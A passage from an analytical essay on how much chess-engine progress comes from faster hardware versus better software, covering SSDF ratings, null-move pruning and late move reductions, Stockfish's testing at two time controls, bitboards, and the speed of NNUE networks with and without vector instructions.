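Rebel's 128 megabytes were possible on a 1990s PC but uncommon. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) records 8 to 16 megabytes for SSDF's Pentium 90 machines. Stockfish 8 also had the same amount of memory at every speed. In hippke's view, the size of the hash table is worth only a few points. The earlier figures for Stockfish with a 1-megabyte table suggest a larger effect for very small memories, but a slow machine fills its table more slowly, so it has less use for a big one. When hammerklavier ran Stockfish on the Pentium 75, a 16-megabyte table fitted easily into the machine's 64 megabytes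 of memory. Fitting the neural network into 8 or 16 megabytes would have been a greater problem for Stockfish 13.

Clock speed alone also does not determine how fast an old processor runs an engine. The 75 MHz Pentium ran Stockfish at least three times as fast as AMD's 133 MHz chip, partly because hammerklavier could compile the program specially for it. Converting a node limit into a year can therefore be off by a factor of several. In his second set of tests, hippke estimated an error of "a factor of a few" for everything before 2000.

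Self-play is another source of error, and it probably makes hardware look more important than it is. Stockfish 8 lost points to a copy of itself with twice the nodes at each of twelve steps, and those losses add up. If self-play exaggerates each loss, as it seems to exaggerate the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13, the slowest versions were stronger than their ratings, and a modern program on an old machine would also be stronger than those ratings imply.

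Lack of tuning works in the same direction. Stockfish's developers test most changes in very short games on modern computers, and the major competitions use games of a few minutes to an hour and a half. As hippke noted, nobody tunes a modern engine for a few thousand nodes per move. He guessed that running Stockfish unchanged on an old machine makes it effectively a few times slower than it could be. At the top of his table, doubling the speed was worth 14 points, but below 137,000 nodes per move it was worth between 86 and 335. The lack of tuning therefore matters most on slow machines, where the tests need the new program at its best. Christiano's design called for whichever modern engine plays best on a small machine, and none of these tests looked for one.

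SSDF's testers avoid the simulation problem because they use real computers. They have often run the same program on two generations of machine, so their list contains some complete two-by-two tables. Sandin and Haworth give these ratings for Shredder 8 and Shredder 12 in the 2020 list.

| | 1.2 GHz Athlon, one core | 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600, four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Shredder 8 | 2800 | 2889 |
| Shredder 12 | 2984 | 3104 |

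The newer computer added 89 points to Shredder 8's rating and 120 to Shredder 12's. Hardware therefore accounts for 29 percent of the 304-point total if the computer is changed first and 39 percent if it is changed last. The 31-point difference is expected, because Shredder 8 could use only one of the four cores, while SSDF ran a 64-bit version of Shredder 12 that used all of them. But each rating has a margin of about 20 points, so the difference has a margin of more than 40 and could be zero. The same change of computer added 119 points to Deep Fritz 8 and 140 to Fritz 12, making hardware's share 38 or 45 percent, depending on the order.

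These tables cover only a few years and one step in hardware, but the rating for each pairing of engine and machine comes from hundreds of slow games on a real machine against many opponents. They also show how much the gain from new hardware can depend on the engine. Moving from the Q6600 to an eight-core AMD Ryzen added 88 points to Wasp 2.01 but only 16 to Stockfish 8, which was already about 350 points stronger. The margins of error are wide here too, about 50 points for Wasp and 40 for Stockfish.

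## Tests of selective search at shallow and deep settings

Matches between whole programs can show whether a newer engine gains more or less from a faster machine than an older one, but not which techniques are responsible. Selective search is a likely cause, because the work it saves and the mistakes it causes both depend on how deep the engine searches. Programmers can measure these effects more directly by changing one technique and testing the engine at several depths.

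Faster machines have probably changed the value of selective search before. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) recounts that until the mid-1970s most chess programs examined only a few moves that seemed plausible. These programs overlooked tactics, and they frequently lost to programs that examined every move once those could reach 5 plies or more. Selective search returned in the early 1990s with null-move pruning, and programs using it or similar methods then took over the world championship. This history suggests that the best approach depended on the depth a machine could reach, but the pruning methods had also improved.

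### Null-move pruning at depths 5 and 12

Null-move pruning relies on the fact that having the move is nearly always an advantage. At a node where Black is to move, for example, it works like this:

1. The engine lets Black pass, so that White moves twice in a row. It skips this step if Black is in check, and it never allows two passes running.
2. It searches the resulting position to a reduced depth, which is the number of plies remaining, minus 1 for the pass, minus a fixed reduction R.
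3. If Black's score is still so good that White would have chosen a different line earlier, the engine drops the line. A real move should serve Black at least as well as a pass.
4. Otherwise, it searches Black's legal moves as usual.

With R = 3, the test searches four plies less deeply than a full search of the node, so at a branching factor of 3 it takes about 1/81 as much computation. It also only has to establish whether the score reaches a certain threshold, not the exact score. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) describes the purpose of such pruning as freeing time for more promising parts of the tree.

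The table shows how many plies the engine has left after a pass when R = 3. A zero means that the engine examines only captures (quiescence search) and then applies its evaluation function.

| Plies already played | 5-ply search: plies left | After a pass | 12-ply search: plies left | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | – | – | 5 | 1 |
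| 8 | – | – | 4 | 0 |

In the 5-ply search, every null-move test after the first move amounts to counting captures. *A better type of adaptive null move pruning* (Romstad, 2003) gives the classic example of what an engine can miss this way. White has a pawn on f6 and a queen on h6, and threatens mate by moving the queen to g7, an undefended square in front of Black's king.

Suppose White can either win a pawn or play the queen to h6, after which Black has no defence. In the 5-ply search, the engine tries the queen move, lets Black pass and looks only at White's captures. The mating move is not a capture, so White seems to have gained nothing. Winning a pawn looks better, so the engine drops the queen move. In the 12-ply search, the engine has seven plies left after the pass and finds the mate immediately. It therefore keeps the queen move, searches Black's real moves and finds that they all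 lose.

Without null-move pruning, the engine would find this mate at depth 4, where the last ply confirms that Black has no reply. With R = 3, it finds the mate at depth 7. The pruning delays the discovery by R plies, so a search that stops at depth 5 misses the mate, while one that reaches depth 12 still finds it. The 12-ply search has the same weakness in its last few plies, but the threats it misses there are at least eight plies away, and the engine will usually have several more turns to notice them. This is why Hyatt, in an exchange that included Corbit, chose R = 3 in a 5-ply search as his example of a dangerous setting.

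Null-move pruning also fails when passing would be the best move. This situation, called zugzwang, occurs mostly in endgames with few pieces, so many programs turn the technique off there. Heinz (1999) left it on in his engine DarkThought until one side had only a king and pawns, partly because the engine searched deeply. In his experience, the benefit of searching deeper outweighed the occasional error. The same choice might have been a mistake on a slower machine.

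### Late move reductions

Late move reductions save work on moves that come late in the engine's list:

1. The engine sorts the legal moves, putting first the best move from an earlier, shallower search, if the hash table has one, followed by promising captures and moves that worked well in similar positions.
2. It searches the first few moves to full depth, which gives it a score to beat.
3. It searches each later move to a reduced depth, only to find out whether the move beats that score.
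4. If it does, the engine searches the move again at full depth. If not, the engine goes on to the next move.

The engine can therefore still choose a good move that comes late in the list. It misses such a move only if the reduced search is too shallow to show why the move is good.

Many engines reduce a move by more when it comes later in the list and when more plies remain. A simple rule of this kind is

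reduction = ln(plies remaining) × ln(position in the list) / 2, rounded down

For the twentieth move on the list, this gives a reduction of 2 plies at depth 5 and 3 plies at depth 12. At depth 5, the engine searches 2 plies after the move instead of the usual 4, so it sees only the opponent's reply and one follow-up. At depth 12, it searches 8 plies instead of 11. The deeper search saves more work, because each ply of reduction divides the work by the branching factor, and it still has 8 plies to find the point of the move. Move sorting also tends to improve as the search deepens, because each finished search leaves better information in the hash table for the next.

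In the thread where michiguel called hash tables a joint gain from hardware and software, Dailey said that null moves and late move reductions don't help much until the search reaches some depth. He said he would not be surprised if, on ancient hardware, modern programs were little stronger than old ones. Blass replied that both techniques work at all time controls, so they should also have worked on an old computer with two hours for 40 moves. Neither supported his view with measurements.

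Stockfish's testing suggests that Blass was right, at least about PCs of the mid-1990s. Stockfish's developers tune its search partly in games of 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. In a 60-move game, that is about 0.27 seconds per move, or 270,000 nodes at a million nodes per second. The 75 MHz Pentium on which hammerklavier ran Stockfish would search more than a million nodes in three minutes. Techniques that help in Stockfish's short games therefore work with less computing per move than a Pentium had in a slow tournament game. The home computers of the 1980s were much slower, and Dailey's doubt may well apply to them.

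### Measurements of null-move pruning

Early programs mostly used R = 1, which is the least risky setting but saves the least work. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu report that later research, most extensively by Heinz, found that R = 2 performed better overall than R = 1 or R = 3.

Heinz's 1999 article on adaptive null-move pruning proposed using R = 3 in the upper part of the tree, where many plies remain, and R = 2 in the lower part. In DarkThought, at depths of 8 to 12 plies, this reduced search effort by 10 to 30 percent compared with R = 2 throughout, without weakening the engine's tactical play. The saving is equivalent to about a seventh to a half of a doubling in speed.

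David-Tabibi and Netanyahu developed verified null-move pruning to use R = 3 everywhere without its tactical weaknesses. When a pass scores well, the engine shortens the remaining search by one ply and continues, instead of ending the search of that line at once. It uses ordinary null-move pruning below that node. If the real moves prove worse than the pass, the position is a zugzwang, and the engine repeats the search at the original depth.

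They tested the method in their research engine Genesis on a 733 MHz Pentium III. The largest test with recorded solutions used 999 positions in which the right move was a sacrifice. The table gives the number of positions solved and, in brackets, the total nodes searched, in billions.

| Depth | Ordinary, R = 2 | Ordinary, R = 3 | Verified, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 762 (0.78) | 760 (0.53) | 782 (0.91) |
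| 9 | 838 (3.74) | 812 (1.32) | 838 (2.54) |
| 10 | 850 (11.58) | 849 (4.87) | 866 (7.89) |

At depth 8, the verified method searched 16 percent more nodes than ordinary pruning with R = 2, but at depths 9 and 10 it searched about a third fewer. On node counts alone, it would therefore look worse on a slow machine and better on a fast one. Yet it was tactically stronger even at depth 8, where it solved 20 more positions. Interpolating between depths 8 and 9 suggests that R = 2 would have solved about 769 positions with the same 0.91 billion nodes, still 13 fewer than the verified method.

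Comparing methods at the same depth is also unfair to R = 3. At depth 8, it solved two fewer positions than R = 2 with 68 percent of the nodes, and at depth 10, one fewer with 42 percent. Judging by these two depths, its compute-equivalent gain over R = 2 seems to grow from about 1.5 to 2.4. Depth 9 does not fit this pattern. R = 3 solved 26 fewer positions there, and R = 2 would have needed only slightly more nodes than R = 3 to match its total of 838. With one set of puzzles and three depths, it is plausible that the gain grows with depth, but the size of the effect is not reliable.

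The same caution applies to David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's claim that the verified method saves more as the search deepens. On 869 middlegame positions, its tree was smaller than the R = 2 tree by 10 percent at depth 9, 15 percent at depth 10 and 52 percent at depth 11. Most of the last increase occurred because the R = 2 tree grew about sixfold from depth 10 to 11, after growing only threefold from 9 to 10. Search trees often grow unevenly between odd and even depths. On the sacrifice positions and a smaller set of 138 tactical positions, the saving did not increase from depth 9 to 10.

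Their tests with forced mates show more clearly how pruning causes errors. The engine searched 8 plies for mates in four, which take 7, and 10 plies for mates in five, which take 9.

| Mates missed | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | Verified, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in four, 434 positions at depth 8 | 1 | 49 | 55 | 3 |
| Mate in five, 353 positions at depth 10 | 6 | 61 | 67 | 13 |

With R = 3, the engine missed 13 percent of the shorter mates and 19 percent of the longer ones, even though it searched the longer ones more deeply. In both tests, the search went only one ply deeper than the mate. A faster machine makes null-move pruning safer for a tactic of a given length because the engine can search more plies beyond it, but it does not lower the error rate for tactics that only just fit within the search.

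R = 1 was the safest setting, but on the 138 tactical positions it searched 2.7 times as many nodes as R = 2 at depth 9 and 5.8 times as many at depth 10. Because the gap was smaller at the shallower depth, someone whose machine was limited to shallow searches would have had less reason to give up R = 1.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu played 100 games with an hour for each game. The verified version beat ordinary pruning with R = 2 by 68.5 points to 31.5, a lead of about 135 Elo points, though the true lead could be anywhere from about 70 to 210. This is good evidence that the method helped at that speed. They played no second match at a different speed, so the result doesn't show how the gain changes with the machine.

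### Does deeper search make evaluation less important?

A better evaluation function could become either more or less valuable as machines get faster. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) argue in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* that a program with perfect knowledge of which positions are won would not need to search, while one that searched every line to the end would not need any knowledge. Their experiments in chess, Othello and checkers supported the idea that search and knowledge can partly replace each other between these extremes.

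It implies that evaluation and extra depth must both eventually lose their value as search deepens. Earlier chess experiments seemed to contradict this for depth. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, note that in several of them a program scored roughly 80 percent against a copy that searched one ply less, a steady gain of about 240 rating points per ply. Junghanns and Schaeffer considered such results misleading and attributed them to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs. They seem to have been right, since Heinz later found diminishing returns in his self-play matches with Fritz.

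However, "eventually" may be a long way off. In a newsgroup exchange with Uski, one participant recalled that in Hans Berliner's experiments, extra depth helped the engine HiTech more than LoTech, a version with less chess knowledge. In 2007, Guid and Bratko had Crafty, Rybka and Shredder search more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games to increasing depths. They found that the returns from deeper search depended partly on the quality of the evaluation function. Similarly, the version of Stockfish 13 with a neural network outperformed the version with a hand-written evaluation function only in larger searches.

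Knowledge and search can therefore reinforce each other at practical depths but substitute for each other near perfect play. A weak evaluation function may misjudge the same kind of position at every depth a machine can reach, so searching extra plies does little to correct the error. This affects how credit is divided, because the combined gain from a better evaluation function and a faster machine could exceed the sum of their separate gains over one range of speeds and fall short of it over another.

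### Stockfish's two time controls

Stockfish's developers test every significant change in games between the old and new versions, usually at two speeds. In *Stockfish scaling*, Schröder asked how the engine performed in longer games. Gary Linscott replied that a change had to succeed first at 15 seconds per game and then at 60. Marco Costalba, another developer, added that many changes had passed the first test but failed the second.

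Costalba also mentioned that the conditions at 60 seconds were stricter, which may explain some of the apparent rank reversals. The size of this effect can be calculated from limits that the project used later. The project plays games until the results clearly favour either a lower or an upper value for the gain in Elo. These values were −0.5 and 1.5 points in the short test, and 0.25 and 1.75 in the long test. A change has an even chance of passing if its true gain is halfway between them, which is 0.5 points in the short test and 1 point in the long one.

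With the usual 5 percent error rates, a change worth exactly half a point at both speeds passes the short test half the time but the long test only about 12 percent of the time, although its value is the same in both. A change worth nothing has almost a one-in-five chance of passing the short test. A failure in the longer games is therefore weak evidence that a change does harm there. To demonstrate a reversal, the developers would need enough games at each speed to measure a gain at one and a loss at the other.

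The project does treat some search settings as dependent on thinking time. Comments in Stockfish's source code mark them as "scalers", tuned for games of three minutes per side plus 1.8 seconds per move, or longer. Anyone who changes them must test at those speeds. If the best value of a setting differs between short and long games, a version with the best value for short games should beat one with the best value for long games when games are short, and lose to it when they are long. The scalers are better evidence of true reversals than the failed tests, although each reversal may be worth only a rating point or two.

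A plain increase in speed behaves differently. The project estimates, from a fit to tests of larger speedups, that 1 percent more speed brings 2.1 Elo points in the short games and 1.4 in the longer ones. A 16 percent speedup gained 32 points at 10 seconds per side and 21 at 60 seconds, each with a margin of about 3. An 8 percent speedup gained 14 and 12 points, too close to tell apart. The Elo gain shrinks in longer games, but the compute-equivalent gain is the same at both time controls, because code that runs 1 percent faster always saves the same proportion of computing. The interaction therefore appears only in Elo, and neither measure shows a reversal.

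Time controls also differ in their increment, the time added with each move. Costalba's tests added only a twentieth of a second per move, to avoid losses caused by communication delays. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, objected that this left too little time for the endgame, where hurried play could decide the result. Costalba replied that an increment of half a second would make games about three times as long, so the project could play only a third as many. The later standard time controls, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move and 60 seconds plus 0.6, have the same ratio of increment to starting time. Before that, a change that helped mainly in endgames could have looked better or worse because the time control left more or less time for them.

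Computer Chess Index (2026) rates complete releases of Stockfish at a short, a long and a very long time control. The table shows the gains in Elo points up to version 18, released in January 2026.

| Versions | Short | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 75 | 94 | 43 |
| 11 to 12 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 12 to 15 | 135 | 117 | 69 |
| 15 to 18 | 92 | 22 | 66 |
| Total, 9 to 18 | 470 | 338 | 268 |

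Every group of releases brought a gain at every speed, but the total gain was smaller in longer games, probably in part because strong engines draw more often. The gain from the switch to NNUE in version 12 also fell, from 168 to 90 points. The network's lead grew in the test of Stockfish 13, but the results are compatible because that test gave both sides equal nodes and began with far smaller searches.

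A single release sometimes appears to gain strength at one speed and lose it at another. Version 15.1 gained 27 points on version 15 in the short games, lost 9 in the long ones and gained 12 in the very long ones. Version 18 gained 29, 0 and 19 points on version 17.1 in the same three settings. A change that hurts only at the middle speed would be hard to explain, and the index gives no margins of error, so these figures are probably noise.

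Reversals between different engines are easier to believe, because the engines differ in many ways. In the discussion with Schröder, Kai Laskos said Stockfish was weaker than Houdini 3 and Komodo 6 in extremely fast games, gained on both as the games got longer, and was at least their equal at long time controls. He was summarising several results and gave no scores. If he was right, a tester's choice of time control would have determined which program seemed to have the better software.

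### Switching techniques on by depth

One could reply that a programmer can make the engine use a risky technique only when the search is deep enough. The same program would then suit every machine, and its improvements would count entirely as software gains.

Engines do work this way, and Heinz's adaptive pruning was an early example. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* describes another, which Mark Lefler tested in 2007. His engine used R = 3 but switched to R = 4 when more than 7 plies remained and the side to move had at least two pieces. The change gained just over 50 points in 100 games against the unchanged engine and about 20 points in a similar number of games against other opponents, which Lefler considered within the error of testing. A participant in *Adaptive R in null move* proposed making R also depend on how late a move came in the list.

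These rules depend on how many plies remain at a node, not on the computer's speed, so they operate within every search. In a simple tree with a branching factor of 2, only about one node in 256 has more than 7 plies left. Lefler's rule would rarely apply, but each cut would remove a large part of the tree. A machine that never searched beyond 7 plies would never use the rule.

Switching a technique on or off by search depth is a good answer to rank reversals. Suppose a technique loses 20 points on an old machine and gains 60 on a new one. If the programmer turns it off on the old machine, the loss disappears, and the new program is at least as good as the old one on both machines. But the interaction between hardware and software only falls from 80 points to 60, because the 60-point gain still requires both the technique and the faster machine.

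The best point to switch between R = 3 and R = 2 can also change when another part of the program changes. Hyatt had followed Heinz's recommendation in Crafty, using R = 3 but switching to R = 2 near the ends of lines. In the thread with michiguel, he reported that he had since added one layer of checking moves to the quiescence search. Crafty could then detect threats like the mate on g7 even with no plies left after a pass, so he could use R = 3 everywhere, which made the engine stronger again. A programmer in 1990 could have had the same idea, so part of the depth that R = 3 seemed to require was due to the software rather than the hardware.

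## Speed measurements of code written for particular processors

The value of selective search depends on how deep an engine can look, whether that depth comes from a fast processor or a long thinking time. Other programming ideas depend on particular processor instructions. Their effect is easier to isolate because a programmer can compile one program for several instruction sets and time each version on the same computer.

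### Bitboards

An engine that uses bitboards keeps one 64-bit word for the squares White occupies, another for the squares with knights on them, and so on. An AND instruction, which keeps only the bits set in both words, finds all of White's knights. Shifting the word for White's pawns by eight bits moves every pawn one square forward, and an AND with the word for empty squares removes the pawns that are blocked. These two instructions handle up to eight pawns, whereas a program that stores the board as a list of squares has to check each pawn separately.

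The engine goes through pieces one at a time. It finds the lowest bit set to 1, whose position gives the piece's square, then processes that piece, clears the bit and repeats, so it never visits an empty square. Luna, a small engine that Szots, Ablett and Rucsandescu discuss in *Introducing Luna* (2026), uses this loop.

A 32-bit processor has to handle each of these words in two halves, so a shift has to carry bits from one half to the other, and finding the lowest bit may mean checking both. *CEGT* (2009), a rating list for engines, put the 64-bit version of Stockfish 1.5.1 48 points above the 32-bit version on one processor. An old rule of thumb, which a post in *Elo versus speed* traces to a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, gives 50 to 70 points per doubling of speed. By that rule, 48 points correspond to running 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. In an argument with Hyatt over who should get the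 credit for 64-bit code, Dailey had proposed a correction of 1.5 to 2 times for Crafty, so his guess was reasonable.

It was not reasonable for every engine. Moving to 64 bits gave Stockfish most of the strength it would gain from a doubling of speed, but the same list found no measurable gain for Deep Shredder 12, whose 32-bit version was 6 points ahead after 800 games.

A forum participant reported that Rybka, the strongest engine on PCs for several years, trailed Shredder and HIARCS by about 100 points on a dedicated chess computer with a 500 MHz processor. This looked like a full rank reversal. The ratings from Sandin and Haworth confirm the gap but suggest a simpler explanation.

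| | 500 MHz chess computer | 1.2 GHz Athlon PC |
|---|---|---|
| HIARCS | 2772 (version 13.3) | 2876 (version 11.1) |
| Shredder | 2703 (version 12) | 2984 (version 12) |
| Rybka | 2628 (version 2.2) | 2923 (version 2.3.1) |

Rybka 2.2 was 75 points behind Shredder 12 on the chess computer, and the slightly newer Rybka 2.3.1 was 61 points behind Shredder 12 on the PC. These gaps are indistinguishable because each rating on the slow machine has a margin of error of about 50 points. The chess computer ran an old version of Rybka. Rybka 3 reached 3072 on the same Athlon, 88 points ahead of Shredder 12. HIARCS can't be used for the comparison because the two machines ran different versions, and HIARCS 14 was 224 points stronger than HIARCS 11.1 on the Athlon.

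The same list has a better test of whether Rybka needed a modern processor. Rybka 3 led Shredder 12 by 90 points on the four-core Q6600, where both engines ran as 64-bit programs, and by 88 points on the Athlon, a 32-bit processor with one core. The difference between the two leads has a margin of error of about 50 points, so a moderate interaction is still possible, but nothing suggests a reversal.

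### How NNUE works

NNUE depends on special instructions much more than bitboards do. Yu Nasu designed it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) describes the evaluation function that most strong shogi programs used at the time, which added up a weight for each group of three pieces according to where they stood. This function was fast because after a move the program had to change only the weights of groups that included the moved piece. But a plain sum cannot express that a piece's position helps in one situation and is worthless in another.

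Most shogi programs that had tried large neural networks ran them on GPUs, many positions at a time. Nasu knew of only one, AlphaZero, that had matched the best conventional programs, and it used specialised hardware. He wanted a network that an ordinary processor could evaluate one position at a time. That suits alpha-beta search, because the engine needs each score before it can decide what to skip next.

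Hisayori Noda put Nasu's design into Stockfish in 2019. *Stockfish NNUE* describes the first network that the Stockfish project adopted, in August 2020. It turns a position into a score as follows:

1. The network has 41,024 inputs for each king, and each input is either 0 or 1. One of them, for example, is 1 if White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on e5. There are 64 king squares, and for each there are 10 kinds of other piece on 64 squares, plus one unused input left over from shogi. At most 30 inputs per king are 1 at any time, one for each piece that is not a king.
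2. Every input has a column of 256 weights, stored as 16-bit integers. The engine adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1. This gives 256 totals for each king, or 512 altogether.
3. The engine replaces totals below 0 with 0 and totals above 127 with 127, so that each fits into 8 bits. This clipping also makes the network more than a plain sum, since a piece's weight stops mattering once a total has passed its limit.
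4. It multiplies the 512 numbers by 8-bit weights to get 32 new totals, divides those by 64 and clips them again. It does the same with a second layer of 32, and combines the result into a single score.

The first layer contains about 10.5 million weights, nearly all of the network, but the engine rarely has to add up the columns from scratch. After a move, it updates the totals:

new totals = old totals − columns of inputs that changed to 0 + columns of inputs that changed to 1

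An ordinary move without a capture turns one input off and another on for each king, so the engine adds or subtracts four columns of 256 numbers, 1,024 in all. Computing the totals from scratch with all the pieces on the board would take 15,360 additions. A capture requires subtracting one more column per king. A king move takes the most computation because every input for that king depends on its square, so the engine has to recompute that king's half of the totals.

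This trick does not work for the later layers. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that most of their inputs can change with every move, so the engine has to compute these layers in full, and the layers have to be small. They still need 17,440 multiplications per position (512 × 32, plus 32 × 32, plus 32).

Vector instructions make this arithmetic fast enough to be practical. AVX2 instructions work on 256 bits at a time, so one instruction can add sixteen 16-bit numbers to sixteen others. The 1,024 additions of an ordinary update then take 64 instructions. Another instruction multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers, which reduces the 17,440 multiplications to 545 instructions, plus some to add the products. A processor without vector instructions has to do these calculations one by one.

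Small integers help because more of them fit into each instruction, but the gain also depends on the processor. In *Basic NNUE questions* (Buijs, Abildskov and jdart, 2021), Buijs reported that his 8-bit code was only about 10 percent faster than his 16-bit code. A participant familiar with Stockfish's code replied that 16-bit numbers need twice the memory and twice as many loads. By his estimate, 8-bit numbers also allow twice as many multiplications per instruction on processors with VNNI, a set of instructions made for neural networks, but only about 1.2 times as many on processors without it. Buijs could not explain his result and suspected a mistake in his code.

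Nasu chose the size of his shogi network so that the program would search as many positions per second as it had with the older function. The network had 125,388 inputs per king, since captured pieces can return to the board in shogi, followed by layers of the same sizes as Stockfish's. On a processor with narrower vector instructions, he would have needed a smaller network to match that speed, so the size of the network depended partly on the processors of 2018.

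### One processor, four instruction sets

In chess, the network was slower than the hand-written evaluation function it replaced. On 13 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added support for VNNI and timed four versions of the engine on one core of an Intel server processor. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* (2020) records the speeds. In the table, "128-bit" is the version for ordinary PCs, which used older vector instructions half as wide as AVX2's.

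| Instruction set | Older function, million nodes per second | NNUE, million nodes per second | NNUE's relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNNI | 2.21 | 1.73 | 78% |
| AVX-512 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 75% |
| AVX2 | 2.19 | 1.61 | 73% |
| 128-bit | 2.19 | 1.35 | 62% |

On a single chip at a single clock speed, the choice of instruction set changed the speed of the older evaluation function by less than 2 percent but made NNUE up to 28 percent faster. This directly measures how much a new program gains from a hardware feature that the old program could hardly use.

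Converting the speeds into rating points requires the value of a doubling in speed, which is about 73 points for Stockfish in one-minute games. For ten-second games, *Useful data* reports that running on eight threads instead of one gained 327 points, and that a single thread given eight times as long was 66 points stronger than the eight threads. The single thread therefore gained 393 points from three doublings of its time, or 131 points per doubling.

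| NNUE's relative speed | Doublings lost | Elo lost in one-minute games | Elo lost in ten-second games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.35 | 26 | 46 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 30 | 53 |
| 73% | 0.45 | 33 | 58 |
| 62% | 0.69 | 51 | 91 |

The same network was worth 25 to 44 points more with the best instruction set than with the worst, depending on the length of the games.

These speeds make NNUE look slightly faster than it is because, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), the developers had restricted the network a week earlier to positions with fairly balanced material and gone back to the faster function for the rest. *Stockfish NNUE* puts the resulting speedup at up to 10 percent and says the original network roughly halved the search speed. *Chess AI* (2021) also reports that NNUE ran at about half the speed. The free chess site Lichess found that, on "middle-aged" processors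 with 128-bit instructions, searching 2.25 million nodes with NNUE took as long as searching 4 million with the older function, a relative speed of 56 percent.

### How slow could NNUE afford to be?

Stockfish played better with the NNUE network than with its older evaluation function, even though the network halved its speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a lead of 93 points in 60,000 ten-second games, and 89 points in 40,000 games twice as long with eight threads per engine, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Both sides had equal time, so these leads already include the effect of the lower speed. The developers added that NNUE's advantage "depends somewhat on the hardware".

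The lead at equal time has two parts:

lead at equal time = lead at equal nodes − (value of a doubling × doublings lost)

NNUE breaks even when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at

break-even speed = 2^(−lead at equal nodes / value of a doubling)

Volunteers ran the games on many kinds of computers, so NNUE's average relative speed there is uncertain. The table gives the break-even point for three possible speeds. It uses 131 points per doubling for the ten-second games and 73 for the longer ones.

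| NNUE's relative speed in the test games | Lead at equal nodes: short, longer | Break-even speed: short, longer |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 152, 123 points | 45%, 31% |
| 62% | 183, 140 points | 38%, 27% |
| 50% | 224, 162 points | 31%, 21% |

So in August 2020, NNUE was the better choice on any machine where it kept at least about 45 percent of the older function's speed, and in longer games about 30 percent was probably enough. All four instruction sets in the benchmark were well above that. The values used for a doubling of speed are the weakest part of the calculation because they come from other matches, but a later experiment supports the figure of 73 points. When Stockfish's developers switched off the incremental updates in 2023, the engine's speed fell by 46 percent and it lost 68 points in one-minute games. That drop in speed equals 0.89 doublings, so each doubling was worth about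 76 points.

Comparing Stockfish 13 with and without its NNUE network gives break-even speeds without conversion from Elo. At 64 million nodes per move, NNUE could have run at 6 percent of the older evaluation function's speed and still matched its playing strength. Below 700 to 800 nodes, NNUE would have had to run at least as fast as the older function. The break-even speed therefore depends on the number of nodes searched per move as well as on the two evaluation functions.

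### Without vector instructions

Lichess encountered the problem when it prepared Stockfish 12 for web browsers. Stockfish runs in a browser as WebAssembly, a portable code format whose standard form had no vector instructions at the time. NNUE was too slow in this format, and an experimental version of WebAssembly with vector instructions did not speed it up enough, so Lichess gave its users the new Stockfish with the older evaluation function.

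That looks like a rank reversal caused by missing instructions, but Lichess called the slowness inexplicable even allowing for their absence, and suspected a bug. A contributor later fixed the slowdown. Lichess then offered Stockfish 13 with its network, which used vector instructions in browsers that supported them, and said it probably searched fewer nodes per second but was still stronger. The users' computers had not changed, but part of the "machine" that runs a browser program is software.

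In July 2026, Daniele Marpino found that his engine, Luna, became so much slower with a network that it seemed to play worse than with its classical evaluation. Jim Ablett replied with a version of the evaluation code that used AVX2, which he said was eight times as fast. Luna's network has 768 inputs and is smaller than Stockfish's first one, but the code adds up the first layer from scratch for every position. Marpino's version therefore lacked both techniques that make NNUE fast, incremental updates and vector instructions. Neither he nor Ablett reported any matches.

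If Stockfish's network also ran eight times slower without vector instructions, the effect on the whole engine would depend on how much of its time went into evaluation. The AVX2 version ran at 73 percent of the older function's speed. The engine would fall to about 16 percent of that older speed if evaluation took half of the AVX2 version's time, or about 27 percent if it took a quarter.

Both speeds are below break-even for ten-second games, so the older function would probably have won those. In the longer games, 27 percent is close to break-even and 16 percent is too slow. For analysing a position for hours, the network would probably have been better even at 16 percent, given how well it did with 64 million nodes. The best evaluation function for a processor without vector instructions therefore probably depended on how long the user let the engine run. But the factor of eight comes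 from one programmer's description of a different engine, and compilers can turn some plain loops into vector instructions automatically, so real programs could differ widely.

The slowdown also affects the earlier estimate for Stockfish 13 on a Pentium 90, a processor with no vector instructions. A fall from 73 percent to between 16 and 27 percent is equivalent to halving the speed 1.5 to 2.2 times. Stockfish 8 lost 87 points per halving between 1.1 million and 273,000 nodes per move, and at that rate Stockfish 13 would lose about 130 to 190 points. This would lower the higher estimate of 3540 to between 3350 and 3410, and shrink the interaction from about −190 points to between about −60 and zero.

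### Larger networks

Stockfish's networks have grown, which might be expected to slow the engine and make the older function competitive again, but nearly all the growth is in the layer that the engine can update incrementally. In *nnue architecture*, a Stockfish source file from 2025, the main network has 3,072 totals in the first layer instead of 256, followed by layers of 15 and 32 instead of 32 and 32. With the same kind of inputs, an ordinary update changes twelve times as many numbers.

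Stockfish did not return to the older function, because the networks improved faster than they slowed the engine down. On one model of AMD processor, the last version without a network searched 2.30 million nodes per second in July 2020, and a version from August 2023 searched 1.29 million. The two measurements used different tests, so the ratio of 56 percent is approximate. The engine lost about 0.84 doublings of speed, or about 61 rating points in one-minute games, and the gain in evaluation easily outweighed this loss.

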